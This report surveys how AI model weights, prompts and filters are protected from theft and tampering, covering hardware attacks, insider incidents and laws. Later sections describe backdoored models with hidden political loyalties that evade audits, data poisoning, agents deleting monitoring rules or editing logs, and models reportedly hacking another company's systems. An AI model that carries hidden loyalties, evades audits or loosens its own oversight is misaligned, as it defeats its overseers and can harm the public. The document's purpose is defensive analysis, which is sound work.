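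| Protection for each block | Same data written twice | Someone alters the block | Someone restores an old copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatable encryption | Looks the same both times | Processor reads nonsense, perhaps without noticing | Processor accepts it |
| Repeatable encryption and a tag | Looks the same both times | Processor notices | Processor accepts it, because the old tag still matches |
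| Encryption and a tag, both using a counter | Looks different each time | Processor notices | Processor notices, if the counter itself is safe |

The counters take up too much space to keep inside the processor. If they are in ordinary memory, an attacker can restore an old counter along with the old data. A second set of counters therefore has to protect the first, and so on up a tree whose root stays in the processor. The structure is similar to the hash tree behind a transparency log.

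The larger the tree, the more memory and extra reads this takes. In a simple design with 64-byte blocks, each block of counters covers eight blocks below it, so the whole tree adds 1/8 + 1/64 + … = 1/7 to the memory, or about 14%. Protecting 512 MB takes 73 MB of counters, and checking one read can require up to seven more. Protecting 1 TB takes about 146 GB of counters and up to 11 extra reads. Processors avoid most of the extra reads by keeping recent counters in a cache, but a 100 MB cache could hold all of the smaller tree and less than 0.1% of the larger one.

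Intel made roughly this choice. According to Chuang and colleagues, its earlier design for personal computers had stronger guarantees but protected at most 512 MB of memory, and Intel gave up those guarantees to support 1 TB on servers. Better designs might have less overhead than this simple one, and the researchers call for more work on them. Intel has told the researchers that no microcode update can change the encryption engine, so existing servers can't benefit.

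Intel offers an optional mode with integrity tags on its recent server processors, and recommends it against Battering RAM, an earlier attack that redirected memory addresses. Against DDRop, the mode stops an attacker from tampering with other customers' guests, but De Meulemeester and colleagues could still forge their own guest's measurement with it on. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel plans to extend TDX with protected connections to other devices, better attestation and encryption that resists quantum computers. None of these would by itself stop a processor from accepting old data.

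### "Out of scope"

Intel and AMD both replied that they had never promised to stop physical attacks. In its announcement about *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel kept its earlier exclusion of such attacks, and AMD said it planned no mitigations. SC Media reports that both companies took the same position on DDRop.

This is defensible for a server in a large cloud provider's data centre. The Ritual engineer's post describes armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of physical access control at Google's sites. An attacker would have to get equipment past these, install it on a live server and leave without anyone noticing. A customer who mainly fears a remote intruder or a rogue administrator working from a keyboard still gets real protection.

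A model is much harder to protect when the person under suspicion owns the machine. Gekker and colleagues write that confidential computing lets developers run secret models on customers' own servers, or on internet providers' equipment, while keeping control of the weights. By the manufacturers' own terms, that holds only if the customer doesn't open the case. Gekker and colleagues estimate that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, while the interposers cost less than a good laptop. The customer wouldn't need to tap the GPU, because a forged attestation report is enough to get the decryption key.

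Placing servers abroad adds the risk that a government will order the operator to provide access. De Meulemeester and colleagues list such orders, rogue technicians and tampering during delivery as ways to install an interposer. A government that can also order the operator to keep quiet may have easier methods, such as demanding a change to the host's firmware.

The risk of losing the weights also grows with the number of sites. If each site has a 1% chance per year of losing them, independently of the others, a developer with 50 sites has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of losing them somewhere within a year. The Ritual engineer points out that more operators can instead help protect integrity, because several can run the same job and compare results, and one honest operator is enough to reveal tampering. No comparable check reveals that an operator has copied the weights.

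### Guarded buildings and lists of known machines

Customers can rely on a facility's guards only if they know the server is inside, and an ordinary attestation report doesn't show that. As of June 2026, Google did not add its own signature to reports from TDX machines on Google Cloud. The Ritual engineer writes that anyone could run Google's published firmware in a basement and get a report that looked the same. Microsoft adds its own signature to Azure's reports, but they describe Microsoft's software layer first and are harder for outsiders to check.

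Intel has published a standard for such signatures, called Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which the owner of a building signs the identifiers of the processors inside it. Resetting a processor gives it a new identifier and makes the old endorsement useless, which would help an owner recover from a stolen key. The tools for the standard hadn't shipped when the post appeared.

A developer can also keep an allow-list of individual processors, as Apple does with its ledger of hardware in Google's data centres. If the list has 500 processors, an attacker has to reach one of those 500 to steal a key that will fool the key server, rather than any trusted processor in the world. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain networks were adopting processor lists and location checks after TEE.fail. Neither measure does much against a site's owner, whose own processors are on the list.

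Servers can also check for added devices at startup. Wilke's dissertation describes a check in SGX and TDX for two addresses that lead to the same piece of memory, a sign of tampering. The Battering RAM device got past such checks by behaving normally at startup and redirecting addresses later (The Hacker News, 2025). DDRop doesn't use duplicate addresses, so this check wouldn't find it. A server could test its memory repeatedly while running, but a device that drops only a few chosen writes could let the test's writes through.

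The remaining option is an enclosure that responds to tampering. Banks keep signing keys in hardware security modules, sealed devices that erase the keys if their sensors detect someone drilling into the case or tampering with the power. These devices hold a few small keys and do simple calculations with them, while a language model needs hundreds of gigabytes of memory and a powerful accelerator.

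### A sealed module for model weights

Gekker and colleagues propose a secure weight module, a single tamper-resistant device that would hold the weights and do all the computation that uses them. It would take in text and return text, and its hardware would have no instruction for reading the weights. The experts they consulted ranked the module eighth in importance for AI security.

The module's memory would have two separate parts. One would hold the weights, and the module could write to it only once. The other would hold the inputs, intermediate results and outputs. Fixed circuits would connect the two so that weights could flow into a calculation but never into the output area. A separate monitor would raise a fault if it detected an invalid operation. The module would contain no operating system, hypervisor or driver, so its trusted computing base would be far smaller than that of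 a confidential virtual machine. Engineers might be able to prove mathematically that the design has certain security properties, which is impractical for an ordinary processor with billions of transistors.

The module's interface needs as much care as its enclosure. Suppose a module holds 140 GB of weights, produces 1,000 tokens per second and has a hidden flaw that lets an attacker encode the weights in its answers. Each token, chosen from a vocabulary of about 128,000, carries about 17 bits, so copying the weights out would take around two years. If the interface also returned the probability of every possible token, at two bytes each, the same flaw could release the weights in about nine minutes. Gekker and colleagues therefore suggest returning only the most likely tokens, hiding the model's intermediate reasoning, adding a little random noise, and watching for suspicious patterns of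 questions.

None of these measures fully prevents distillation, in which someone trains a second model to imitate the first one's answers. Gekker and colleagues call this an open problem for many uses. Most of the module also has yet to be built:

| Part | What is missing |
|---|---|
| Interface | A way to limit how much the answers reveal, comparable to the decades of research behind today's hardware security modules |
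| Accelerator | A chip that runs language models quickly but can do nothing else |
| Enclosure | Specifications that go beyond the current standard, FIPS 140-3, whose authors didn't design it explicitly for nation-state attackers; leading firms estimate 18 months to four years of development |
| Attestation and keys | Rules for who creates, holds and replaces the keys, and updates that don't open a gap in the protection |
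| Complete module | All of the above in one device; likely several years from production |

Gekker and colleagues suggest aiming for a slowdown of less than 10%. They expect the accelerator's design to limit speed more than the security features do, but nobody can measure this until someone builds the accelerator. Heat may also be a problem, since a sealed case must shed several hundred watts without leaving openings for probes. Links between modules would need their own protection, as they do with GPUs.

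Even a finished module wouldn't protect everything that keeps an AI service safe. If the output filter ran on an ordinary server next to it, the customer could disconnect the filter and talk to the model directly. The module would also have to contain the filter and check the system prompt's signature, which would make it larger and harder to verify.

### Chips that enforce rules on their owners

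Some proposals would use similar hardware against the owner of an AI chip. US export rules restrict where companies can sell the most powerful accelerators, but the seller usually can't tell where a chip is once it has left the warehouse. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would require export-controlled chips to have a way to verify their location and require exporters to report diverted chips.

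A server at a known place can check a chip's location by timing its reply. The server sends a random number, which the chip signs with a built-in key and returns. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,000 km away. The owner can delay the reply but can't make it arrive sooner. However, the test locates the key rather than the chip itself. An owner who extracts the key, as TEE.fail did with Intel's, could leave it on a cheap computer near the server and ship the chip anywhere.

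Rules about what a chip computes are harder to enforce. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) notes that even NVIDIA's H100 has no sealed log of its use, and that an administrator of the host can reset, forge or suppress its counters. The researchers looked for tests that don't require trusting the chip. In these tests, an inspector sends the GPU a puzzle at an unpredictable time and measures how long it takes to solve. If an idle GPU needs two seconds, one using half its capacity for secret training might need four.

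Monfared and colleagues tried puzzles that occupy different parts of a GPU. Some need many parallel attempts, some need a long chain of steps that extra processors can't shorten, and some use the large matrix multiplications typical of AI models. Another test checks that data is in the GPU's own fast memory. They present the results as indications of use, not proof. The puzzles consume power and computing time, and an owner could answer them with a spare GPU of the same type.

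NVIDIA objects to building controls into its chips. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that "kill switches" and backdoors would create weaknesses for hackers and hostile governments to exploit. He compared them to the Clipper chip, a failed US scheme from the 1990s that gave the government a way into encrypted calls. NVIDIA also has a commercial interest in opposing such controls, because foreign customers may avoid chips that the US government can track. Later that year the company announced optional software that lets data-centre owners monitor their own GPUs, including their location.

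The objection is strong against a remote off switch. Anyone who stole its key could disable many data centres at once, and the MegaRAC flaw showed how a remote management channel can give outsiders control of servers. The objection is weaker against a location check that only signs a number and returns it, since an attacker who took over that function would gain little. But if nothing happens to an owner who stops answering the check, there will be pressure to add a penalty, most obviously switching the chip off.

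Imperfect hardware may still be more useful for enforcing export rules than for protecting weights. A thief has to succeed only once to copy a model, whereas a smuggler has to defeat the check on every chip. If each chip took 15 minutes, the time the Ritual engineer gives for TEE.fail, 10,000 chips would take 2,500 hours, or more than a year of one person's work. A government could easily pay for that, though a small smuggling ring might find it a nuisance. The estimate is rough because TEE.fail reads the memory of a server's main processor, and extracting a key from inside a GPU could be much harder.

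## How do AI developers limit their own staff and leaders?

A company that develops and runs its own model writes the approved software, holds the signing keys and employs the people who review changes. Its staff and leaders can therefore get around many of the defences that keep out a cloud provider. The best-documented failures are at xAI, whose chatbot Grok answers questions on the social network X.

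In February 2025, X users noticed a new line in Grok's system prompt telling it to ignore sources that said Donald Trump or Elon Musk, xAI's founder, spread misinformation. As Nolan reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (2025), co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had added the line without asking anyone because they thought it would help. xAI removed the line after users complained. Babuschkin argued that the system was "working as it should", since xAI let users see the prompt. The visible prompt allowed users to find the change, but only after Grok had started following it.

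At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed Grok's prompt again, and Grok began answering questions about baseball and television with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement reprinted by VentureBeat, xAI said the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its code review. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks to prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. According to Newsday (2025), xAI gave this explanation nearly two days after the change. xAI didn't name the person or explain how they had avoided the review, and no outsider has confirmed its account.

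xAI did start publishing prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. But on 7 July an update led Grok to post antisemitic messages for about 16 hours, according to Maginative (2025). Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI blamed "deprecated code", which made Grok susceptible to extremist posts by X users. xAI also blamed some of the instructions Grok had received. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that one of these instructions had never appeared in the published prompts. xAI was copying prompts to GitHub by hand, and he suggested making publication automatic whenever a new prompt goes live.

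| Change | xAI's explanation | What could have stopped it | What could have revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | An employee didn't ask anyone | Servers that reject a prompt without a second person's signature | Visible prompts, as happened |
| May 2025 | Somebody bypassed code review | The same signature check, with keys that the editor of the prompt can't use | Monitoring for answers that are off the subject |
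| July 2025 | An update introduced old code | Tests of the complete system, then release to a few users first | Automatic publication of every instruction the servers load |

A second signature would probably not have helped much in July, because xAI described that change as a faulty update rather than an unauthorised one. Monitoring also works best against obvious changes. People soon notice a chatbot that brings up South Africa in a conversation about baseball, but they might not notice one that slightly favours a politician when asked about an election.

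On 12 July, Musk posted that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok's political answers through the system prompt. Nothing suggests that he bypassed a check. But when a company's owner works on the prompt himself, a review rule protects the prompt only if the reviewer can refuse him.

### Insiders at other developers

In October 2024 ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, confirmed that it had fired an intern who "maliciously interfered" with the training of its AI models, according to Fortune (2024). The South China Morning Post (2024) reports that an internal notice accused him of altering code to disrupt a research project because he was unhappy with how his team allocated resources. ByteDance denied rumours that the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 GPUs and cost tens of millions of dollars. It later sued him, and Insurance Journal (2024) describes such a lawsuit against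 an intern as unusual.

ByteDance could have limited the damage from the alleged sabotage by letting interns run their own experiments but requiring a colleague to approve changes to code that other people's training jobs use. Defences against copying would not have helped, because the alleged sabotage didn't require taking anything out of the company.

At Anthropic, the problem was people using models without their normal safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key (a password that programs use), which let them use models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable models, which was accessible for about two weeks without the filters that block dangerous biological requests.

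Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took weights or customer data. The contractors could reach a version of the model that ran without a filter, so they didn't have to alter one. Developers need such versions for testing and research, but they should restrict access to them about as tightly as access to the filter's settings.

Outsiders alerted xAI in February 2025 and Anthropic in April 2026. The public seldom hears about the attempts that internal monitoring stops, so these cases can't show how often it succeeds.

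### RAND's five security levels

Much of developers' thinking about security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research institute RAND. It describes five security levels, each defined by which attackers a developer should be able to stop from stealing its weights. The budgets below are RAND's rough upper limits for a single operation.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Budget |
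|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders, such as disgruntled employees | $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies | $10 million |
| 5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations | $1 billion |

RAND recommends keeping all copies of a model's weights on a few closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people who can access the weights. It considered security level 5 beyond what any developer could achieve at the time. An employee working for a foreign government may have that government's resources, so reaching level 3 doesn't protect a developer against every insider.

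These levels concern theft, and some of the best defences against theft do nothing to prevent alteration. If a developer's weights take up 1 TB and its network lets only 1 MB per second leave the protected servers, copying the weights out would take nearly 12 days, which gives the security team time to notice. An employee who raises the output filter's threshold changes only a few bytes and sends nothing out, so the network limit doesn't prevent the change. To address this gap, Banerjee and Aarne recommend that NIST write a voluntary framework for protecting AI systems throughout their development.

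### What the developers promise

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's security levels in recommendations that aim to prevent theft of model weights. It recommends level 2 for models that could substantially help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, level 3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and level 4 for models that could fully automate it.

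The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger security for models whose capabilities it rates "High". The controls it lists include least-privilege access and independent security audits. These controls would restrict many kinds of misuse by staff, but the framework has no separate rules for changing a system prompt or an output filter.

Anthropic publishes more detail. Its report on the ASL-3 Standard, a set of protections for models that could help people make biological or chemical weapons, lists limits on outgoing data and a system that requires authorisation from two people. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap gives target dates for further work, and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes new limits on the company's own staff. The table shows the status of these measures in the roadmap of 19 October 2026, except where it gives another date.

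| What Anthropic wants to protect | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, against copying | Limits on outgoing data; authorisation by two people | In use since 2025 |
| Weights, against replacement | A check that answers come from one specific set of weights | Prototype |
| Training, against tampering | Stronger security for internal systems | Due July 2027 |
| System prompt | Publication of the main text, but not the descriptions of the model's tools | In use in July 2025 |
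| Filters and other safeguards | Controls to stop staff from accidentally running agents with weaker protections | In development in August 2026 |
| Logs | Central records of all critical development work, which AI searches for suspicious behaviour | Due January 2027 |

The listed protections against copying are further along than most of those against alteration. The check on answers could catch an insider who secretly replaced the approved model with another. While building it, Anthropic began signing all its internal token traffic, which has already revealed one rare, harmless error. The planned control on agents is meant to prevent accidents, so a determined employee might still get around it.

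Other developers were less open about their prompts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind published the system prompts of its leading models. Outsiders who noticed a suspicious change in those models' behavior therefore had no official prompt to check.

### Do they keep these promises?

Outsiders have little evidence of how AI developers limit their own staff and leaders. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, estimates that leading developers are roughly at RAND's security level 3, and so not protected against nation-states. The estimate is one commentator's judgement, and no independent audit has confirmed it.

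*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that Anthropic probably falls short of the security standard in its main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Under a version quoted in the post, ASL-3 security had to protect the model weights against most attackers, including internal employees and corporate espionage teams. The post argues that this covers espionage teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The post's conclusion is an outsider's inference about controls that Anthropic keeps partly secret.

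The same policy promised controls against "basic insider risk" but excluded sophisticated insiders and those working for a foreign state from its scope. A company can therefore meet its published standard and still be vulnerable to an engineer who knows the monitoring system well.

Much of what the public knows comes from the developers themselves. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) praised Anthropic for disclosing alarming problems that it could have kept quiet. He called the report a moderately positive sign, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". With regular outside audits, readers would have less need to presume this.

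Gekker and colleagues consulted experts, who ranked methods for auditing AI companies seventh in importance. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells such audits and whose researchers helped design the study. Independent reviewers checked whether this had biased the paper's recommendations.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a very large model and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders.

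The law lets each company choose its own measures, so a developer could comply by publishing a weak plan and following it. A developer that ignores its published plan, even a strong one, could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For the smallest company covered, that is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty.

Companies must also report critical safety incidents to the state. Accessing or modifying a model's weights without authorisation counts as one only if it results in death or injury. The Grok changes would not have qualified, because they altered instructions and code around the model and caused no known physical harm. The contractors' use of Mythos Preview would not have qualified either. Anthropic (2026) has proposed counting any deliberate, malicious and unauthorised change to a covered model's weights, whether or not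 anyone is hurt.

The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The code calls for background checks on employees and contractors who could read or change unreleased weights, and for limits on who has access. xAI signed the code's safety and security chapter, while Meta refused to sign any of the code. Companies that don't sign must still meet the act's requirements another way.

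Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, a much larger potential penalty than California's. The EU and California rules on insider access both focus on unreleased weights. Neither specifically requires two people to approve a change to the system prompt or output filter of a public chatbot.

It is also unclear how US law applies to the insiders themselves. Banerjee and Aarne write that the Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. They write that other cases would probably fall under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but that, as far as they know, no court has tested how that act applies to employees who subvert a model using their legitimate access.

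### A model with a hidden loyalty

These rules mostly help a company control its staff. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, are more concerned about the people in charge. They argue that the head of an AI company or a government could use AI to seize power, partly by giving models a hidden loyalty. Their argument has four steps:

1. People who try to seize power usually need help from many others, such as soldiers and officials, who may refuse.
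2. Sufficiently capable AI systems could do much of this work instead.
3. Whoever controls a model's training can influence whom it serves. They could also train it to behave normally until it has a chance to help its secret master.
4. As AI takes over more of AI research, a leader would need fewer human accomplices. A disloyal model could also pass its loyalty on to the models it helps to train.

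A hidden loyalty would be especially dangerous if governments, armies and companies all used the same model. They would believe it worked for them, but it would favour one person whenever the stakes were high enough.

The argument depends on models becoming capable enough to pursue someone's interests without detailed instructions. Banerjee and Aarne judge that current models lack the awareness and independence for this but may acquire them soon. No leader is known to have installed such a loyalty. Many people now work on training a leading model, and any of them might notice something odd and report it, though this protection weakens if step 4 is right.

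Controls run by a company's leaders can't remove the danger that those leaders will misuse their access. Requiring several people to approve new weights stops one engineer from acting alone, but a chief executive who can dismiss the approvers can replace them with more willing people, rewrite the rule, or declare the training data confidential so that the approvers accept a model without examining it. Monitoring has the same weakness if every alert goes to people who report to the chief executive. Banerjee and Aarne cite Enron, Theranos and Volkswagen (for its emissions fraud) as companies whose leaders had too much power and too little accountability.

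### Giving someone else the power to refuse

The obvious way to limit a leader is to give part of the decision to people the leader can't dismiss. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal safety group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision. But a board's formal power may not be enough. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days of his dismissal.

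Members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust help choose the company's board but have no financial stake in the company. Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has let the trust request an outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi complains that the company promises to make a good argument for safety and then judges the argument itself. The trust's power to request a review partly answers this complaint, though it is weaker than the power to block a model.

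A company could go further by giving an outside body one of two keys needed to sign new weights. The chief executive could then order staff to train a disloyal model but couldn't put it on the public servers without the outside body's key. The chief executive could still run the model privately on other machines, so the company would also have to track how its computing power is used. The outside body would also need some way to recognise a disloyal model, or it could sign one by mistake.

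Employees can act as another check. SB 53 protects staff who work on serious risks if they report a danger to the authorities, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Anthropic shares the full version of its safety roadmap with all full-time employees, its board and the trust. But employees can only report what they know about, so a leader planning something secret would involve as few of them as possible.

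### What auditors can find

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested whether outside auditors could find a hidden loyalty in a model. They trained three open Qwen-2.5 models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, to favour a particular politician. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would help the politician, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants.

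The training taught the model to refuse in many near misses, such as when the same extreme views were expressed in support of a different politician. In new test conversations, the models showed the loyalty about 70% of the time when they were supposed to. They showed it in at most 2.5% of conversations that didn't meet the conditions, and in at most 1% of those about other politicians.

Lamerton and Roger then questioned the models as an auditor might, without access to their weights or training data. They used five methods, including asking directly about hidden loyalties and writing the start of an answer for the model to complete. They repeated the tests with different amounts of advance knowledge.

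| What the auditor knew | Share of attempts in which the five methods found the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The above, and when this loyalty appears | 0% |
| That secret loyalties exist, and which politician this one favours | 0% to 17%, depending on the method and model |

An automated auditing program called Petri did no better when it wasn't given the politician's name. Even when it was given all the information, the results were hard to interpret, because the smallest original model also gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of the audits.

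Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate how concerning each of 100 randomly chosen training conversations was. This revealed harmful examples even when they made up only 3.125% of the data, although the rating model's precision fell as that share decreased. Models trained on this diluted data still showed the loyalty more than half the time.

The sample size an auditor needs depends on how rare the harmful examples are. If 3.125% of examples are harmful, a random sample of 100 has about a 96% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.96875¹⁰⁰). At 0.1%, the chance is only about 10%, and an auditor would need nearly 3,000 examples for a 95% chance. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters. If those were hidden among 100 million documents,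 a 95% chance of sampling even one would require reading about 1.2 million documents, which AI could do but a team of people couldn't.

The auditor also has to recognise a harmful example. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned data even when told exactly how the attack worked. A leader who wanted to hide a loyalty could also give the auditors a different set of data. To detect this, the auditors would need a record of which data went into the released model, made during training and outside the leader's control. A transparency log of data hashes could provide that record without making the data public.

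Anthropic used to check a representative sample of the data and rewards from the later stages of training against its published rules for the model. It stopped doing this routinely because the checks found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. A recent repeat on a sample of training data found nothing either. Stopping the routine checks is a reasonable way to save effort if the main worry is mistakes. The lack of findings is less reassuring if the worry is that someone deliberately hid a loyalty in the model, since the checks would miss one that was hidden well.

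In its October roadmap, Anthropic promised to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments can support evaluators who work inside AI companies. The proposal is to cover who pays the evaluators, what they can see and how to protect their independence. Lamerton and Roger's results suggest that it should also include access to the training data, because conversations with the finished model reveal little.

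### Published rules of behaviour

Davidson and his co-authors also propose that developers publish rules for how their models should behave, including a rule against helping anyone seize power. OpenAI has a Model Spec, and Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models. Staff and outsiders can check a model against these documents. A leader who openly added a rule that the model must obey the chief executive would have to explain it to the public.

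A leader with bad intentions would leave the hidden rule out of the published document, as xAI's published prompts left out an instruction that the company later blamed for Grok's behaviour. Publication can also come late. Anthropic promises to update its public constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new version, so a model could follow unpublished rules until then. Developers could close this gap by having servers refuse to run any model whose rules aren't yet public, but someone would still have to test whether the training data matched the published rules.

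### Cost, speed and leaks

The most common objection to all these controls is that they slow research down. Suppose a developer's researchers start 200 training jobs a day, and a second person needs 15 minutes to review each one. The reviews would take 50 hours a day, which is more than six people's full-time work, and hurried reviewers would probably stop reading carefully. It makes more sense to exempt small experiments and review only the few runs that could produce a released model or a powerful internal one. Employees could try to pass off an important run as a small experiment, so the computing system would have to enforce a size limit on unreviewed runs.

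Stricter isolation also reduces productivity. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that it could move its work to isolated networks within one or two years. It has since built prototype environments to measure how much productivity would fall, but hasn't published a figure. A developer that accepts this loss alone may fall behind less careful competitors, which is an argument for legal requirements that apply to all developers.

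Leaks are a more difficult objection. The best defence against a disloyal leader is to let more people check what they do, but that conflicts with the best defence against theft, which is to give fewer people access. Every outside auditor is another person a thief could bribe or hack, and the misuse of Anthropic's models began with contractors. Gekker and colleagues recommend developing personnel vetting suited to sensitive AI work, which would help with auditors as well as staff. Anthropic also omits parts of its roadmap from the public version, partly to avoid revealing its defences to attackers.

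Auditors could do most of this work without a copy of the model by running tests on the developer's machines through a narrow interface that returns scores and selected examples but never weights. This would reduce the risk of theft, but the developer would control the machines that produce the evidence. The auditors would need attestation to confirm that the test ran on the released model, and a direct way to report their findings to someone other than the chief executive.

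## What changes when the operator is an AI agent?

AI agents now do much of the work at AI developers that used to require an employee's login. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that engineering at an AI developer includes writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training runs. An agent needs access to the company's code and servers to do this work, and the easiest way to provide it is to lend the agent an engineer's credentials.

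Anthropic published figures in September 2026 on AI's role in its research and development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. By the company's own measure, its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic said that none of the work it measured was fully autonomous.

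Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, according to a stock-market filing described in Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the filing doesn't define a contribution and that the figure comes from internal records no outsider has verified.

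The research organisation METR spent 11 weeks investigating how Anthropic uses AI in its research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that people remained in control but saw "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can check little of this.

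### Agents that can change themselves

A human administrator may be able to change their own permissions, but can't edit their own brain. An AI agent's weights, permissions and monitoring rules are all data on the company's computers. If the agent can write to that data, it could change the model that runs in its next session, give itself new permissions, or exempt some of its commands from monitoring. If it can also edit the logs, it could delete the records of what it did.

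An agent might remove a safeguard without any malicious intent. Suppose an engineer tells an agent to get a stalled job running, and a monitoring rule stopped the job. If the agent has permission to delete the rule, it might do so just to complete the task.

Agents can also affect their successors. Infobae reports that Claude already helps produce training data, run automated evaluations and safety audits, and write and review code. A fault in one version could therefore affect both the data used to train the next version and the tests that should reveal the fault. To reduce this risk, a developer can keep the tests and their results in a system that no agent involved in training can write to, and require people to approve changes to the tests.

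It is harder to stop an agent from loosening its own limits indirectly. Forbidding an agent to edit its permissions achieves little if the company generates those permissions from code that the agent writes. When a model writes most of a company's code, some of that code may well enforce the limits on the model. People can't read all of it closely, but they can list the files that control agents' permissions, monitoring, logs and releases, and require human approval for changes to those files or to the list itself.

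A related danger is that an advanced AI system might attack the infrastructure that hosts it. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted wanted developers to study how this could happen, and ranked that work fifth in cost-effectiveness.

### An agent that maintains an inference cluster

Suppose an agent looks after 200 of the inference servers from earlier sections. It finds failing servers, restarts them, and takes broken ones out of service. The servers may run the same model as the agent, in which case a new release on the cluster also changes the agent. Its permissions could look like this, with illustrative numbers:

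| Call | Who can make it | Conditions or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read metrics and fault records | Agent | Return no prompts or answers |
| Restart a server or take it out of service | Agent | Keep at least 190 servers running; exclude the machines that run the agent's monitor and store its logs |
| Make the output filter stricter | Agent | Stay within the fixed bounds |
| Make the output filter more lenient | Agent, with a person's approval | Stay within the fixed bounds |
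| Install a release | Agent, with a person's approval | Accept only signed, current versions; update a few servers first |
| Run diagnostic commands on a faulty server | Agent, with a person's approval | Take the server out of service and remove its keys first; end access after 30 minutes |
| Read or change the weights; change the system prompt | Never the agent | It could copy or alter the model, possibly its own |
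| Change permissions, create credentials or approve requests | Never the agent | It could remove its other limits |
| Change monitoring rules; edit or delete logs | Never the agent | It could hide what it had done |
| Sign software or weights | Never the agent | It could make an altered version pass as genuine |

The limit on restarts has to apply to the whole cluster. If the company ran 200 copies of an agent and each could restart one server an hour, together they could restart every server at once. The sequence-of-calls test for administrative interfaces must also cover the agents' combined permissions.

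Even a restart can weaken monitoring, because an agent that restarted the machine running its monitor would be unsupervised for several minutes. The interface should not let the agent restart that machine, and it should reject the agent's calls whenever the monitor isn't running.

Some faults will need a command that isn't in the table. The agent could then call an engineer, who decides whether to use break-glass access. This may leave a server idle overnight, but one server is only 0.5% of the cluster's capacity, so the company can usually wait.

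Writing these limits into the agent's instructions isn't enough. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI wrote in early September 2026 that it had paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The systems an agent can reach therefore have to block whatever its instructions forbid.

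### Controls that still work

Narrow interfaces work as well for agents as for people because the server checks the request, regardless of why the caller made it. For example, a threshold limit of 0.85 blocks out-of-range requests whether they come from a careless engineer, a thief or a faulty agent.

Short-lived credentials also work for agents, but an agent can do much more than an engineer before one expires. In an hour, an engineer might type 100 commands, while an agent making one call per second could make 3,600. An agent's credential should therefore also limit the number of calls and expire as soon as the task ends.

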